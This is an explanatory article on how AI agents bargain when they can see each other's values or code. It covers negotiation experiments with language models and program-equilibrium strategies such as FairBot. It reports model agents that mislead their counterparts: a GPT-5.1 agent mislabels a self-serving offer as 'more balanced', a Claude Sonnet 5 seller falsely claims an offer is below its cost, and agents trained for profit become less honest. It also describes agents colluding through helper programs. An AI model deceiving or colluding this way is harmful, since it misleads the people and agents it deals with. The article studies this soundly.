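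A seller who can't see the buyer's value also does worse if she can't commit to a single offer. Suppose she can make a second offer after a refusal, and both sides lose 10% of their gains by waiting for it. The buyer knows she will lower her price, so he may refuse the first offer even if it is below what the item is worth to him. Her best first price is then $465, followed by $423. She sells 58% of the time instead of 50%, but her average earnings fall from $250 to $233. If she used an agent that could prove it would never make a second offer, her average earnings would return to $250, but she would sell only 50% of the time.

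### Agreement, efficiency and division

Bargainers should agree more often when they can see each other's values and take turns making offers. With evenly spread values, Rubinstein's model predicts that every worthwhile sale goes through, compared with 56% in the best equilibrium with sealed offers and hidden values. If the agents make offers simultaneously, theory gives no definite prediction, because even with visible values they could always agree, never agree, or fall anywhere in between.

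Efficiency should improve less than the number of deals. Making every worthwhile sale would raise the number of sales by 78% but total gains by only 19%, because most of the additional sales would yield small gains. If reading and checking each other's limits cost more than a few dollars per negotiation, some of these sales would no longer be worth making.

How the agents divide the surplus depends on which values each can see and who makes the offers. When both values are evenly spread, the buyer gains an average of $70 per meeting in the best hidden-value equilibrium. He gains an average of $83 if both values are visible and the agents split the surplus equally, but nothing if the seller can see his value and make a final offer. The buyer's agent therefore has good reason to hide his value unless the rules protect his share, for example by letting the agent disclose it only to a program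 that has committed to an equal split.

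## What happened when language models were shown each other's private values?

In experiments, language models reached agreement about as often as bargaining theory predicts, but they often divided the gains in ways the theory doesn't predict.

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models in three settings: swapping goods, a sealed-price auction, and haggling over a single item. In most runs, copies of the same model dealt with each other, and each copy was told to maximise its own gain. At the lowest level of disclosure, an agent knew only its own values. At the middle level, it also received a hint, such as which good the other agent preferred. At the highest level, it saw the other agents' exact values.

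### Swapping two goods

Suppose Carly's agent has three units of copper and one of tin, and Bob's agent has one of copper and three of tin. Each unit of copper is worth $5 to Carly and $55 to Bob, and each unit of tin is worth $95 to Carly and $45 to Bob. If they swap three units of copper for three of tin, Carly gains $270 and Bob gains $30, for a total of $300, the largest possible. Bob's agent can find this trade knowing only that Carly prefers tin. If it can see her exact values, it can also work out that she would give all three units of copper for one unit of tin. That trade gives Bob $120 and Carly $80, so Bob gains four times as much, but the total falls to $200.

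Erdogan and colleagues call an offer like this an *extractive counteroffer*. It raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the other agent's gain and the total gain, compared with the offer the other agent has just made. The researchers counted these offers using the agents' true values. Their 90 markets had numbers like those above. The first agent had more to gain from extraction in 30 markets, the second agent did in another 30, and the two had equal amounts to gain in the remaining 30. Each pair of agents could exchange up to eight messages.

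Seeing exact values instead of rankings lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, and GPT-5.1's from 97.2% to 88.4%. It raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6% and GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9% to 79.0%. The two models that improved had done badly with rankings, so the exact numbers could help them more. The other two were already close to the maximum and could do little with the extra information except claim a larger share.

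In the markets that favoured the second agent, GPT-6 Sol's extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 also made more of these offers, and its total gains fell too. But the number of extractive counteroffers alone doesn't predict whether total gains will fall, because GPT-6 Luna made more of them in every group of markets and still achieved higher total gains.

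Seeing exact values also lets an agent check the other's claims. In one negotiation, a GPT-5.1 agent described its counteroffer as "more balanced" although it raised the agent's own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent, which could see both sides' values, objected, and they settled on a more even trade.

The prompt may have encouraged extraction. It told agents that equal gains were not an objective, that they should not accept an offer merely because it was profitable, and that they should make a better counteroffer if the other side was likely to accept it. An owner who wanted to deal with the same supplier again would probably write a different prompt.

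The effects also appeared when different models traded with each other. Pairs of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.6 percentage points when shown each other's exact values in the markets that favoured one agent. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 gained between 10.8 and 23.8 points, depending on the group of markets.

### Ten goods, and a mediator

With two goods, the agents reach the maximum by swapping everything that each has in abundance, and they need only rankings to find that swap. With ten goods, the same rule achieves only 43–72% of the maximum, because some of the transfers lower the total. Seeing exact values improved the results of nine of the ten models in the ten-good markets, while GPT-6 Sol's barely changed. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. Erdogan and colleagues used only six basic markets for this test, each played twice with the goods' names swapped. Adding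 goods also changed the opportunities for extraction, so the difficulty of finding a good trade may not fully explain the reversal.

Agents that can't see each other's private values can partly make up for it by exchanging more messages. When the experimenters raised the message limit from two to twelve in two-good markets, GPT-5.1 gained 30.6 points when its agents started out knowing only their own values, but only 2.8 points when they could already see everything.

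Exact values did no harm when they went to a mediator with a different goal. The mediator, a third copy of the model, was told to maximise the two agents' total gain. It proposed one trade, which each agent privately accepted or refused. With exact values, the four models tested this way came close to the maximum. When the agents negotiated directly in the same 30 markets, all four models did better with rankings than with exact values. But a mediator with only rankings, or with no information about values, did worse than direct negotiation because it had to propose a trade without being able to ask questions. This arm of the experiment changed the goal, the prompt and the procedure at once, so it doesn't show which change made exact values safe to disclose.

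### One sealed price each

In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask. At the middle level of disclosure, agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and how the sellers ranked by cost.

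The table shows total gains as a share of the maximum for five of the ten models.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash, did worse when shown exact values. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, and the agents would have achieved over 99% of the possible gains if every profitable pair had traded. But with every model, sellers set their asks further above their costs, and with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash, buyers bid further below their values, so many bids no longer reached the asks. The laptop sale failed in the same way when the buyer bid $450 and the seller asked $550, though each could see the other's limit.

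The losses were largest in markets with the most to divide. Where even the least profitable efficient trade was worth 35 to 50 points, nine models completed fewer trades when shown exact values. Where that trade was worth only 2 to 8 points, several models completed more trades with exact values, probably because the range of prices that suited both sides was too narrow to find by guessing.

All six pairings of different models also did 4.9 to 14.6 points worse with exact values. Three of these pairings included Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had done better with exact values when paired with copies of itself.

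When values were hidden, the agents did well because they named prices close to their own limits. This costs their owners money whenever the other side would have accepted a worse deal. The experimenters had set the models to low reasoning effort. Agents that reasoned for longer might hold out for better prices even without seeing the other side's values, which would shrink the advantage of hiding them.

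### Haggling over one item

In the third setting, a buyer and a seller took turns offering prices for one item. Erdogan and colleagues told both agents that the seller's cost and the buyer's value came from the same range, $20 to $100, but used only cost and value pairs that made a deal possible. At the middle level of disclosure, a verifier confirmed that some price would suit both sides. Each negotiation had a limit of two, four or six messages, and the last message could only be an acceptance or a refusal.

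To measure how evenly agents divided the surplus, the experimenters scaled the product in the Nash bargaining solution so that an equal split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. Selling the $400–$600 laptop for $450 would score 0.75.

With four messages, seeing exact values raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%, but the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24, about the score of a 94-to-6 split. With six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, while its average score fell from 0.89 to 0.17. The failures at the middle level support the point that agents can know a deal exists and still fail to agree on a price.

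The lopsided splits are close to what theory predicts under these rules. The maximum number of messages was always even, so the agent that spoke first also made the last offer, and neither agent lost anything by delaying. A purely self-interested first speaker that could see the other side's limit would therefore reject every offer until it could make the last one, then claim almost the whole surplus.

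GPT-5.1 often bargained in roughly this way. When the agents had six messages and knew each other's exact values, 17 of its 30 negotiations went to the last possible offer, and in 13 of those the agent demanded more than it had demanded before. When the agents knew only that a deal existed, 5 of 30 went that far. In Grok 4.7's negotiations, one of the agents usually proposed a nearly equal split, but they then agreed on an unequal one. Grok 4.7 sellers took 98.7% of the surplus when they spoke first and 17.4% when they spoke second.

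With only two messages, the first speaker makes a single final offer, and it can judge how much to take if it knows the other side's exact value. GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer increased their share from 68.8% to 97.3% when they were shown the buyer's value. When the buyer made the offer, the sellers' share fell from 27.4% to 0.4%.

Most models reached a more equal split in longer conversations, contrary to the theory. With exact values, the average score of GPT-6 Sol's agreements rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 0.24 to 0.92. With six messages, and counting failed negotiations as zero, seven of the ten models scored better overall with exact values than with the verifier's hint. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 scored worse.

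Exact values helped most when the surplus was small. When it was $15 or less, they raised the score of every pairing of different models by 7.7 to 77.7 points out of 100. When it was above $35, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 lost 13.3 to 28.4 points. A small surplus is harder to find than a large one and gives the models less to fight over.

Agents could also bluff when values were hidden. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of $22.40 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of $25 was below its cost. The buyer, whose value was $26.60, finally offered $26. The seller refused again and missed a profit of $3.60. Claude Sonnet 5 agents also tried to accept offers that would have lost them money in 13 of 180 negotiations where the other side's value was hidden, although in 11 of these cases they had written in their notes that they should refuse. They never did this when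 they were shown the other side's exact value.

### The side that knew less got more

In the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, when only one side could see the other's limit, that side took less than half of the surplus, contrary to the standard prediction.

Five models negotiated prices for cheap groceries and household goods. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and named a price at the same time, under the midpoint rule. The experimenters ran 80 negotiations per model in each of four conditions. An agent that couldn't see the other's limit was told the range that limit came from. This table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

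| Model | Both informed | Only seller informed | Only buyer informed | Neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 70.1% | 31.8% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4% | 69.4% | 35.1% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 66.1% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 59.2% | 33.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1% | 58.3% | 34.5% | 40.4% |

The opening offers explain much of this. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was somewhere between $1.20 and $2.10. An uninformed buyer typically opened about a fifth of the way up the range, which here would be $1.38, below most sellers' limits. Across all the products, 66% of uninformed buyers and 71% of uninformed sellers opened with an offer beyond the other side's true limit. When both sides were informed, only 5–7% did.

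The uninformed agents then made larger concessions than the informed ones, but they had started so far away that they still finished ahead. Informed agents seem to have treated the other side's limit as a limit on their own first offer. Informed sellers made final offers that were worse for themselves by 13% of the surplus than when both sides were informed, and informed buyers made offers that were worse by 21%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the effect to Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, since an agent that doesn't know how unreasonable its demand is can hold to it more firmly.

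The agents' messages mattered less than their prices. When the experimenters removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed buyer lost about half of its advantage, but the uninformed seller kept most of its own. Informed agents also misled the other side without profiting from it. A judging model rated their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete helpfulness). A second judging model distinguished misleading from lying differently, but also rated every model's informed agents well below the midpoint.

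Agents closed between 97.5% and 100% of deals in every condition. The experimenters made these deals unusually easy, so the result doesn't show that hidden limits are harmless. They drew the seller's limit from the lower half of a price range and the buyer's from the upper half, so the two ranges never overlapped. For rice, a price of $2.10 always suited both sides, and both agents had enough information to know it. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here.

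### Training agents for profit

An owner may not accept an agent that gets a worse price when it knows more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, using its share of the surplus as the reward. A buyer trained with access to the seller's limit lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus. A seller trained with access to the buyer's limit raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method. With the method that produced the 47% increase, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

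The trained agents also became less honest, although the reward did not measure honesty. On the 0–4 scale, the trained buyer's honesty score fell by about 0.35 and the trained seller's by up to 0.72. The effects on price and honesty also appeared with goods costing up to $10,000.

Training can make an agent a stronger bargainer and still reduce total gains. Trained sellers closed deals at a rate 13 or 28 percentage points lower than untrained ones, depending on the method. The experimenters also trained one model to play both roles against itself. When only one side was informed and this model acted as the seller or on both sides, total gains fell by 4% to 14% of the surplus.

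The uninformed side had an advantage with the five larger models but not with Qwen3-8B before training, so it isn't certain that training would change the larger models in the same way. Still, the result suggests that owners could train them to exploit information they now fail to use.

### Trouble turning information into a better price

Other experiments suggest that models don't use everything they learn about their counterparts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite work by Cosentino and others (2026), whose agents understood the other side accurately but didn't obtain better concessions as a result.

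In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models bargain with a program whose rules the experimenters knew completely, so they could calculate the best possible play and measure how far each model fell short. The program's reservation price, urgency and bargaining stance were hidden from the models. In some runs, the experimenters gave the model the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would have assigned to these hidden facts at each point. This closed 1% of the gap to the best possible play for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, but made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse.

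In other runs, Zhang and colleagues revealed the hidden facts instead of probabilities. This closed the whole gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and most of it for Grok 4.20, but hardly any of it for GPT-4o-mini. Claude and Grok could thus use a definite number much better than a set of probabilities. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because in a separate test the researchers report, strong models closed only a limited part of the gap even when shown the hidden information.

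Informative messages lowered the models' profits. The program's wording reflected its true stance in some negotiations and was neutral in others. All thirteen models won less of the surplus, by roughly 1 to 7 percentage points, when the wording was informative. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly wording led the models to concede too much.

In the supply-chain experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer knew whether demand for a product was high or low, the seller didn't, and the two had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Buyers who made the first offer largely revealed their demand, asking for an average of 78 units when it was high and 42 when it was low. Sellers who went first proposed about 60 units, the average of the two cases, which suited neither case. In the theoretical equilibrium, a seller would instead make an offer that only a buyer with high demand would accept.

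The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of these negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before counting the cost of delay. But they took three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory. At the discount rates in the experiment, this delay left them with 66.2% of the surplus instead of 96.4%. Real software can finish a round in seconds, so the loss from delay would usually be much smaller. Demand was hidden from the seller in every run, so the experiment can't show how much time disclosure would have saved.

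The informed buyers had no consistent advantage. Their average share of the surplus was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

### Why the protocol matters

Seeing each other's exact values reduced gains most when agents had only one chance to name a price. Claude Opus 5.5 lost nearly a third of its gains in the sealed auction, but reached nearly equal splits in six-message haggling with the same kind of information. In haggling, an agent can refuse a greedy offer and propose something else, while in a sealed auction the pair can't try again.

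The damage also depends on whether the surplus is fixed. When two agents bargain over the price of one item, a successful greedy offer only shifts money between them. But a greedy agent swapping goods may increase its share by trading fewer units, which loses some of the possible gain. With many goods, however, agents that don't know the exact values may never find the best trades.

The chance to revise an offer may also explain why the uninformed side did well in one experiment and badly in another. Over six rounds, an uninformed agent can open with an extreme demand and back down if necessary, but in a sealed auction the same demand would lose the sale. When Erdogan and colleagues gave exact values to only one side of their auctions, that side's share of the gains rose in all four models tested. In two-message haggling, sellers who made the only offer also earned more in all ten models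 when they alone could see the other side's value. In longer conversations, the pattern varied by model.

Disclosure would probably let agents see at once when no deal is possible, but these experiments mostly left out this benefit. When Erdogan et al. and Miceli-Barone et al. tested haggling over one item, they used only buyers and sellers who could profitably trade. In a third of Zhang et al.'s negotiations, no price suited both sides. Twelve of the thirteen models never agreed to a deal in these cases, even with the other side's limit hidden, so disclosure would have saved them time rather than prevented bad deals.

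## Can agents that read each other's code keep a bargain without a court?

Even after two agents agree on a good deal, each may gain by breaking it. Suppose Bob has a spare laptop battery and Carly has a spare screen. Each part is worth $1 to its owner and $3 to the other person. The pair is worth $5 to either of them, because a customer needs both. Their agents agree to swap. Each agent must then tell its owner's warehouse to ship the part or keep it, without knowing what the other agent has done. The table shows the value each owner ends up with, Bob's first.

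| | Carly ships | Carly cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob ships** | $3, $3 | $0, $5 |
| **Bob cheats** | $5, $0 | $1, $1 |

If Carly ships, Bob gets $3 by shipping and $5 by cheating. If she cheats, he gets nothing by shipping and $1 by cheating. He does better by cheating either way, and so does she, which leaves each with $1 instead of the $3 they would get if both shipped. Economists call this a *Prisoner's Dilemma*. People often avoid this outcome with a contract that a court would enforce, but a lawsuit over a small trade between software agents would cost far more than the goods.

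Language models also cheat in this situation. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), nine models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and all except GPT-4o, the oldest, cheated essentially every time.

### A program that deals only with its own copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which two owners each submit a program that reads the other program's text before deciding. The programs are in equilibrium if neither owner could do better by submitting a different one.

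Visible code doesn't help by itself. If Carly can see that Bob's program always ships, her best reply is to cheat. Bob needs a program whose decision depends on hers, and Tennenholtz's example is very short:

*If the other program is identical to this one, ship. Otherwise, cheat.*

If both owners submit this program, both parts ship and each owner gets $3. If Bob submits anything else, Carly's program detects the difference and cheats, so Bob gets at most $1. Neither owner can gain by switching programs, and the penalty for cheating is automatic.

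The arrangement binds Bob only if he can't replace his program later or phone his warehouse to cancel.

It is also easy to break by accident. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space in either program would make both cheat, and so would rewording the rule in one of them as "if the programs are different, cheat; otherwise, ship", which means the same thing. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a comment in the code, which doesn't affect what the program does.

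A marketplace could avoid this by giving every agent the same file, with separate instructions for buyers and sellers. Firms that write their agents independently could instead list other programs they trust, but somebody would have to examine each one in advance and update the list with every new version.

### A program that looks for a proof

Judging the other program by what it does would be better. Bob's program could run Carly's to see whether it ships. But if hers does the same, his program runs hers, which runs his, and so on, and neither ever reaches a decision.

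Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced running the other program with reasoning about it. Their program, FairBot, follows this rule:

*Look for a mathematical proof that the other program will ship to this one. If there is one, ship. Otherwise, cheat.*

Nobody can cheat FairBot as long as the axioms it uses don't prove falsehoods. It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. They might both find proofs and ship, or both find nothing and cheat, and either would be consistent with their rules.

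Vladimir Slepnev showed that they ship. His argument relies on *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic about any statement S. If we can prove that "if S is provable, then S is true", the theorem tells us that we can prove S itself. Here, S is the statement that both programs ship:

1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs ship.
2. Then there is a proof that Carly's program ships, so Bob's program finds it and ships. There is also a proof that Bob's program ships, so Carly's program ships.
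3. We have now proved that if S is provable, S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. Each program finds the proof it needs, and both ship.

Löb's theorem can look like a trick because we seem to get S from nothing. Its proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then S is true." Suppose L is provable. Then we can prove both what L states and that L is provable, which together give us a proof of S. We already know that if S is provable, it is true. So if L is provable, S is true. This is what L states, so we have proved L. Since L is provable, S is true, and these steps are the proof of S.

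The same argument can't lead the programs to cheat, because FairBot ships if it finds a proof that the other program will ship, and cheats only if it doesn't.

Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and often even if they use different axioms. A real program can't search forever, but Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length still cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit is high enough.

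FairBot also ships to a program that ships to everyone, so it gets $3 when it could have cheated and gotten $5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would cheat an always-cheater before it ships. A program that ships to everyone fails this test. To prove that FairBot passes, PrudentBot needs an extra axiom that arithmetic is consistent, because it has to rule out FairBot finding a false proof that the always-cheater ships. An owner who hopes to deal with generous partners again might prefer FairBot.

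Proof search is hard to use on realistic software. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. A counterpart who wants to cheat can also write code that is especially hard to analyse.

### A program that simulates the other

Oesterheld found a way to run the other program without getting stuck, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018):

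*With a small probability e, ship. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do whatever it does.*

When two of these programs meet, Bob's runs Carly's, which runs Bob's, and so on. At every step there is a probability e that the current program ships without running the other, which ends the chain. Each program above it then copies that decision, so both owners' programs always ship. If e is 10%, the chain has ten steps on average. This resembles *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated dealings that starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move.

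Suppose Carly submits a program that always cheats. Bob's program ships with probability e, which gives her $5, and otherwise copies her and cheats, which gives her $1:

5e + 1 × (1 − e) = 1 + 4e

She would get $3 by cooperating, so always cheating doesn't pay if e is at most 1/2.

But Carly could also cheat only some of the time. If e is 1/2 and her program ships half the time, Bob's ships 75% of the time. She then gets an average of $3.125, which is slightly more than $3. To rule this out, consider a program that cheats with a small probability d. Keeping her part when Bob ships his gains her $2, or 2d on average. Bob's program copies her cheating with probability 1 − e, and she loses $3 each time it does, or 3(1 − e)d on average. Cheating a little doesn't pay if

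3(1 − e) ≥ 2, which gives e ≤ 1/3

The same limit rules out cheating more often, and it depends on the payoffs. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) uses a version in which a successful cheat earns $4 instead of $5, and e can then be as high as 2/3.

A lower e reduces what a cheater gains but makes the simulations longer. At e = 1%, two of these programs would need chains of 100 steps on average. That is trivial for a short script but would be slow and expensive if every step called a large language model.

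According to the note, FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program also cooperate with each other, as long as PrudentBot tolerates the small chance that the simulating program ships to a cheater. So Bob and Carly could each choose any of these three without consulting each other and still complete the swap. Tennenholtz's program cheats all three, and they cheat it in return.

| Program | Against a reworded version of itself | Against one that always ships | Against one that always cheats |
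|---|---|---|---|
| Ships only to its copy | Cheats | Cheats | Cheats |
| FairBot | Ships | Ships | Cheats |
| PrudentBot | Ships | Cheats | Cheats |
| Simulating program | Ships | Ships | Ships with probability e |

### Good bargains and bad ones

Programs can enforce much more than an even swap. Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem*, which describes every outcome that a program equilibrium can produce. Each player has a guaranteed minimum, the most it can secure if all the others do their worst to it. Any outcome that the players' strategies can produce is possible in a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least this minimum.

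The proof extends the idea of a program that makes deals only with copies of itself. Each player is meant to submit the same program, which lists what each player should do and how the others should punish any player whose program differs. If they all submit it, they get the agreed outcome. A player who submits a different program gets at most the minimum it could guarantee itself, so it has no reason to deviate.

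The name comes from an older theorem about players who meet repeatedly. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) explains that patient players can sustain the same kind of outcomes by punishing each other in later rounds. Programs that read each other's code can sustain them in a single meeting, because the code already contains the punishment.

In the swap, the guaranteed minimum is $1. Suppose the agreed text has Bob always ship and Carly ship only 40% of the time. Bob gets $1.20 on average and Carly gets $4.20. If Bob submits any other program, Carly's program cheats and he gets at most $1, so he has no better option. The result is unfair, and it wastes value because they get $5.40 in total when they could have had $6. Both owners submitting programs that always cheat is also an equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing alone.

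In the laptop example, two programs could enforce any price from $400 to $600 if each refused to deal with any program except the other. Readable code can therefore make a bargain binding, but the agents still have to agree on which bargain to make.

Simulation is more limited than copying. Oesterheld's original program can reach only some of the outcomes in the folk theorem, and it doesn't generally work with three or more players. With three players, each program has to run two others, and each of those has to run two more in turn. If e is 10%, the average number of simulations grows by a factor of 1.8 at every level and exceeds 350 by the tenth.

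Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, proved a folk theorem for programs that simulate each other and share a source of random numbers, which lets all the simulations at one level stop together. They also proved that without such a source, programs like these can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

### Agents made of numbers

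The programs so far follow written rules, but a neural network is a long list of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, asked when such adjustments would lead selfish agents to cooperate. In their simplest model, each agent has one visible setting, θ, and Bob's agent ships with probability

σ(θ_Bob + γ × θ_Carly)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. The *coupling* γ measures how strongly each agent responds to the other's setting. When γ is zero, the agents ignore each other.

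Suppose both settings are zero, so each agent ships half the time. If Bob raises his setting slightly, his agent ships more often by some small probability d, and Carly's ships more often by γd. His extra shipping costs him $1.50 × d, because on average he gets $1.50 when he ships and $3 when he cheats. Her extra shipping gains him $3.50 × γd, because it is worth $3 to him when he ships and $4 when he cheats. Raising his setting therefore pays if

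3.5γ > 1.5, which gives γ > 3/7, or about 0.43

Todorov and colleagues simulated agents that adjusted their settings step by step to increase their own profit. In this game and three others, the agents switched from cheating to cooperating close to the point given by the formula.

Agents can learn to cooperate even when cooperation isn't stable. At a coupling of 0.7, agents that start near the midpoint learn to ship, but full cooperation isn't an equilibrium. If Carly's setting is at its maximum of 5 and Bob drops his to near the minimum of −5, his agent ships only about a quarter of the time, while hers still ships about 86% of the time. He gets almost $4 instead of $3. Small adjustments wouldn't lead him to that setting, but an owner who tried very different settings would find it. At a coupling of 1.5, Carly's agent responds so strongly that no such change would earn Bob more.

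Todorov and colleagues also let agents based on small neural networks learn the coupling. Agents that started with a coupling of 1.5 came to cooperate, but agents that started without any response to each other didn't reliably learn one. Developers who want agents to use each other's code may have to build in that response, because training for profit alone may not produce it.

In the main model, owners can change the setting but not the formula. If Bob could also change the formula, he could keep a cooperative-looking setting and still cheat, because Carly's agent responds to the setting without checking what his agent will do with it.

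### Tournaments between programs

Reading the other side's code helped very little when people first wrote programs for this kind of game. In June 2013, Alex Mennen announced a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with visible source code, according to LessWrong's index page *Open Source Game Theory*. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random (Glass, 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*). The organisers of a later tournament gave entrants a built-in command for safely simulating an opponent.

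Oesterheld recalls in the interview that programs in an early tournament searched each other's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and cheated anyway.

Filan entered a later contest on Manifold, a prediction-market site. The programs had to be short and fast, and some just searched their opponents' code for text that seemed to promise cooperation. Each person could enter up to three programs, and people could also bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to enter a favourite and two helpers that cooperated only with it and cheated everyone else, then bet on the favourite. One owner could use several agents in the same way in a marketplace, so reading each other's code can also help agents collude.

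### Language models as readers

Language models can read and write code that a simple word search couldn't analyze. Because a neural network's raw numbers are hard to read, Lin and colleagues propose that agents act through short, readable programs, which language models would interpret and revise.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when comments were removed and the strategies' names were masked, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled. Models made more mistakes on programs that used random numbers.

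Reading this accurate could be good enough for the swap. Suppose each agent ships if it judges the other honest, and misjudges it 12% of the time. Two honest agents would then get about $2.87 each on average, while a cheater that met an honest agent would get only $1.48. But nobody wrote the 239 strategies to fool a reader, and a cheater's owner would look for code that models misjudge far more often. The test also covered only how a program treats an opponent that always cooperates, not whether it would punish a cheater. Today's models are much better than o4-mini at both reading code and writing misleading code.

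In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for each other to read. Each pair of programs played ten rounds, and then the agents saw the results and each other's code and wrote new programs. Each run had ten of these cycles. Some prompts told the agent only to maximise its payoff, some also told it to avoid deception and exploitation, and others encouraged deception.

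The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the others did, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. The cooperative agents wrote mostly defensive programs and lost a modest amount of money to the other two types.

The agents' programs analysed each other's code most in the first set of games and much less afterwards. By then, the agents had seen their opponents' earlier code and results, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple programs that responded to past moves, such as versions of tit for tat. Repetition may therefore explain much of the cooperation. Bob and Carly couldn't rely on repetition, because their swap happens only once.

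Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate how a population would change if the more successful types became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, and which type took over depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour, the agents that maximised their own payoffs always took over. A cooperative program is harder to write for that game because it has to handle positions and movement as well as past behaviour.

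### Strategies in plain language

If a language model will interpret the code anyway, an agent could publish its strategy in ordinary prose. Glass tested this with nine written strategies. In each encounter, one player had 60 units of money and could split them equally or take everything. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the strategy of the player with the money required. Every strategy faced every other, and a copy of itself, in both roles.

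The scoring gave less weight to each extra unit of money, so receiving a share raised a player's score about five times as much as giving one lowered it. A strategy could therefore share with about five players without a net loss if doing so persuaded one more player to share with it.

| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with you | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 59.0 |
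| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

The other four strategies also shared on conditions and scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it.

When Mirror meets its copy, sharing and taking are both consistent with the rule, as they seemed to be for two FairBots, but here no theorem determines which one happens. The model interpreting the rule chose sharing, so the result depended on how that model tends to read such rules.

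GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. But in eight encounters, safety filters stopped Claude Fable 5 from reading one harmless strategy, and another model had to read it instead. An agent could lose deals because its harmless text sets off such a filter.

Strategies designed to reward cooperation didn't always cooperate with each other. Cooperation coalition took from Generous because Generous shared with everyone, which helps cheats survive. Chivalry punished any strategy that would take from Generous, so Chivalry and Cooperation coalition took from each other.

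The ranking depends on which strategies Glass included. Seven of the nine shared conditionally and only one always took, which favoured conditional sharing. Glass acknowledges that no strategy can be best against every opponent, because somebody could always write an opponent that singles it out. The interpreter applied each text exactly as written, so a player couldn't publish a generous strategy and then take the money. In a real market, somebody would have to make agents follow their published strategies.

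### Similarity in place of code

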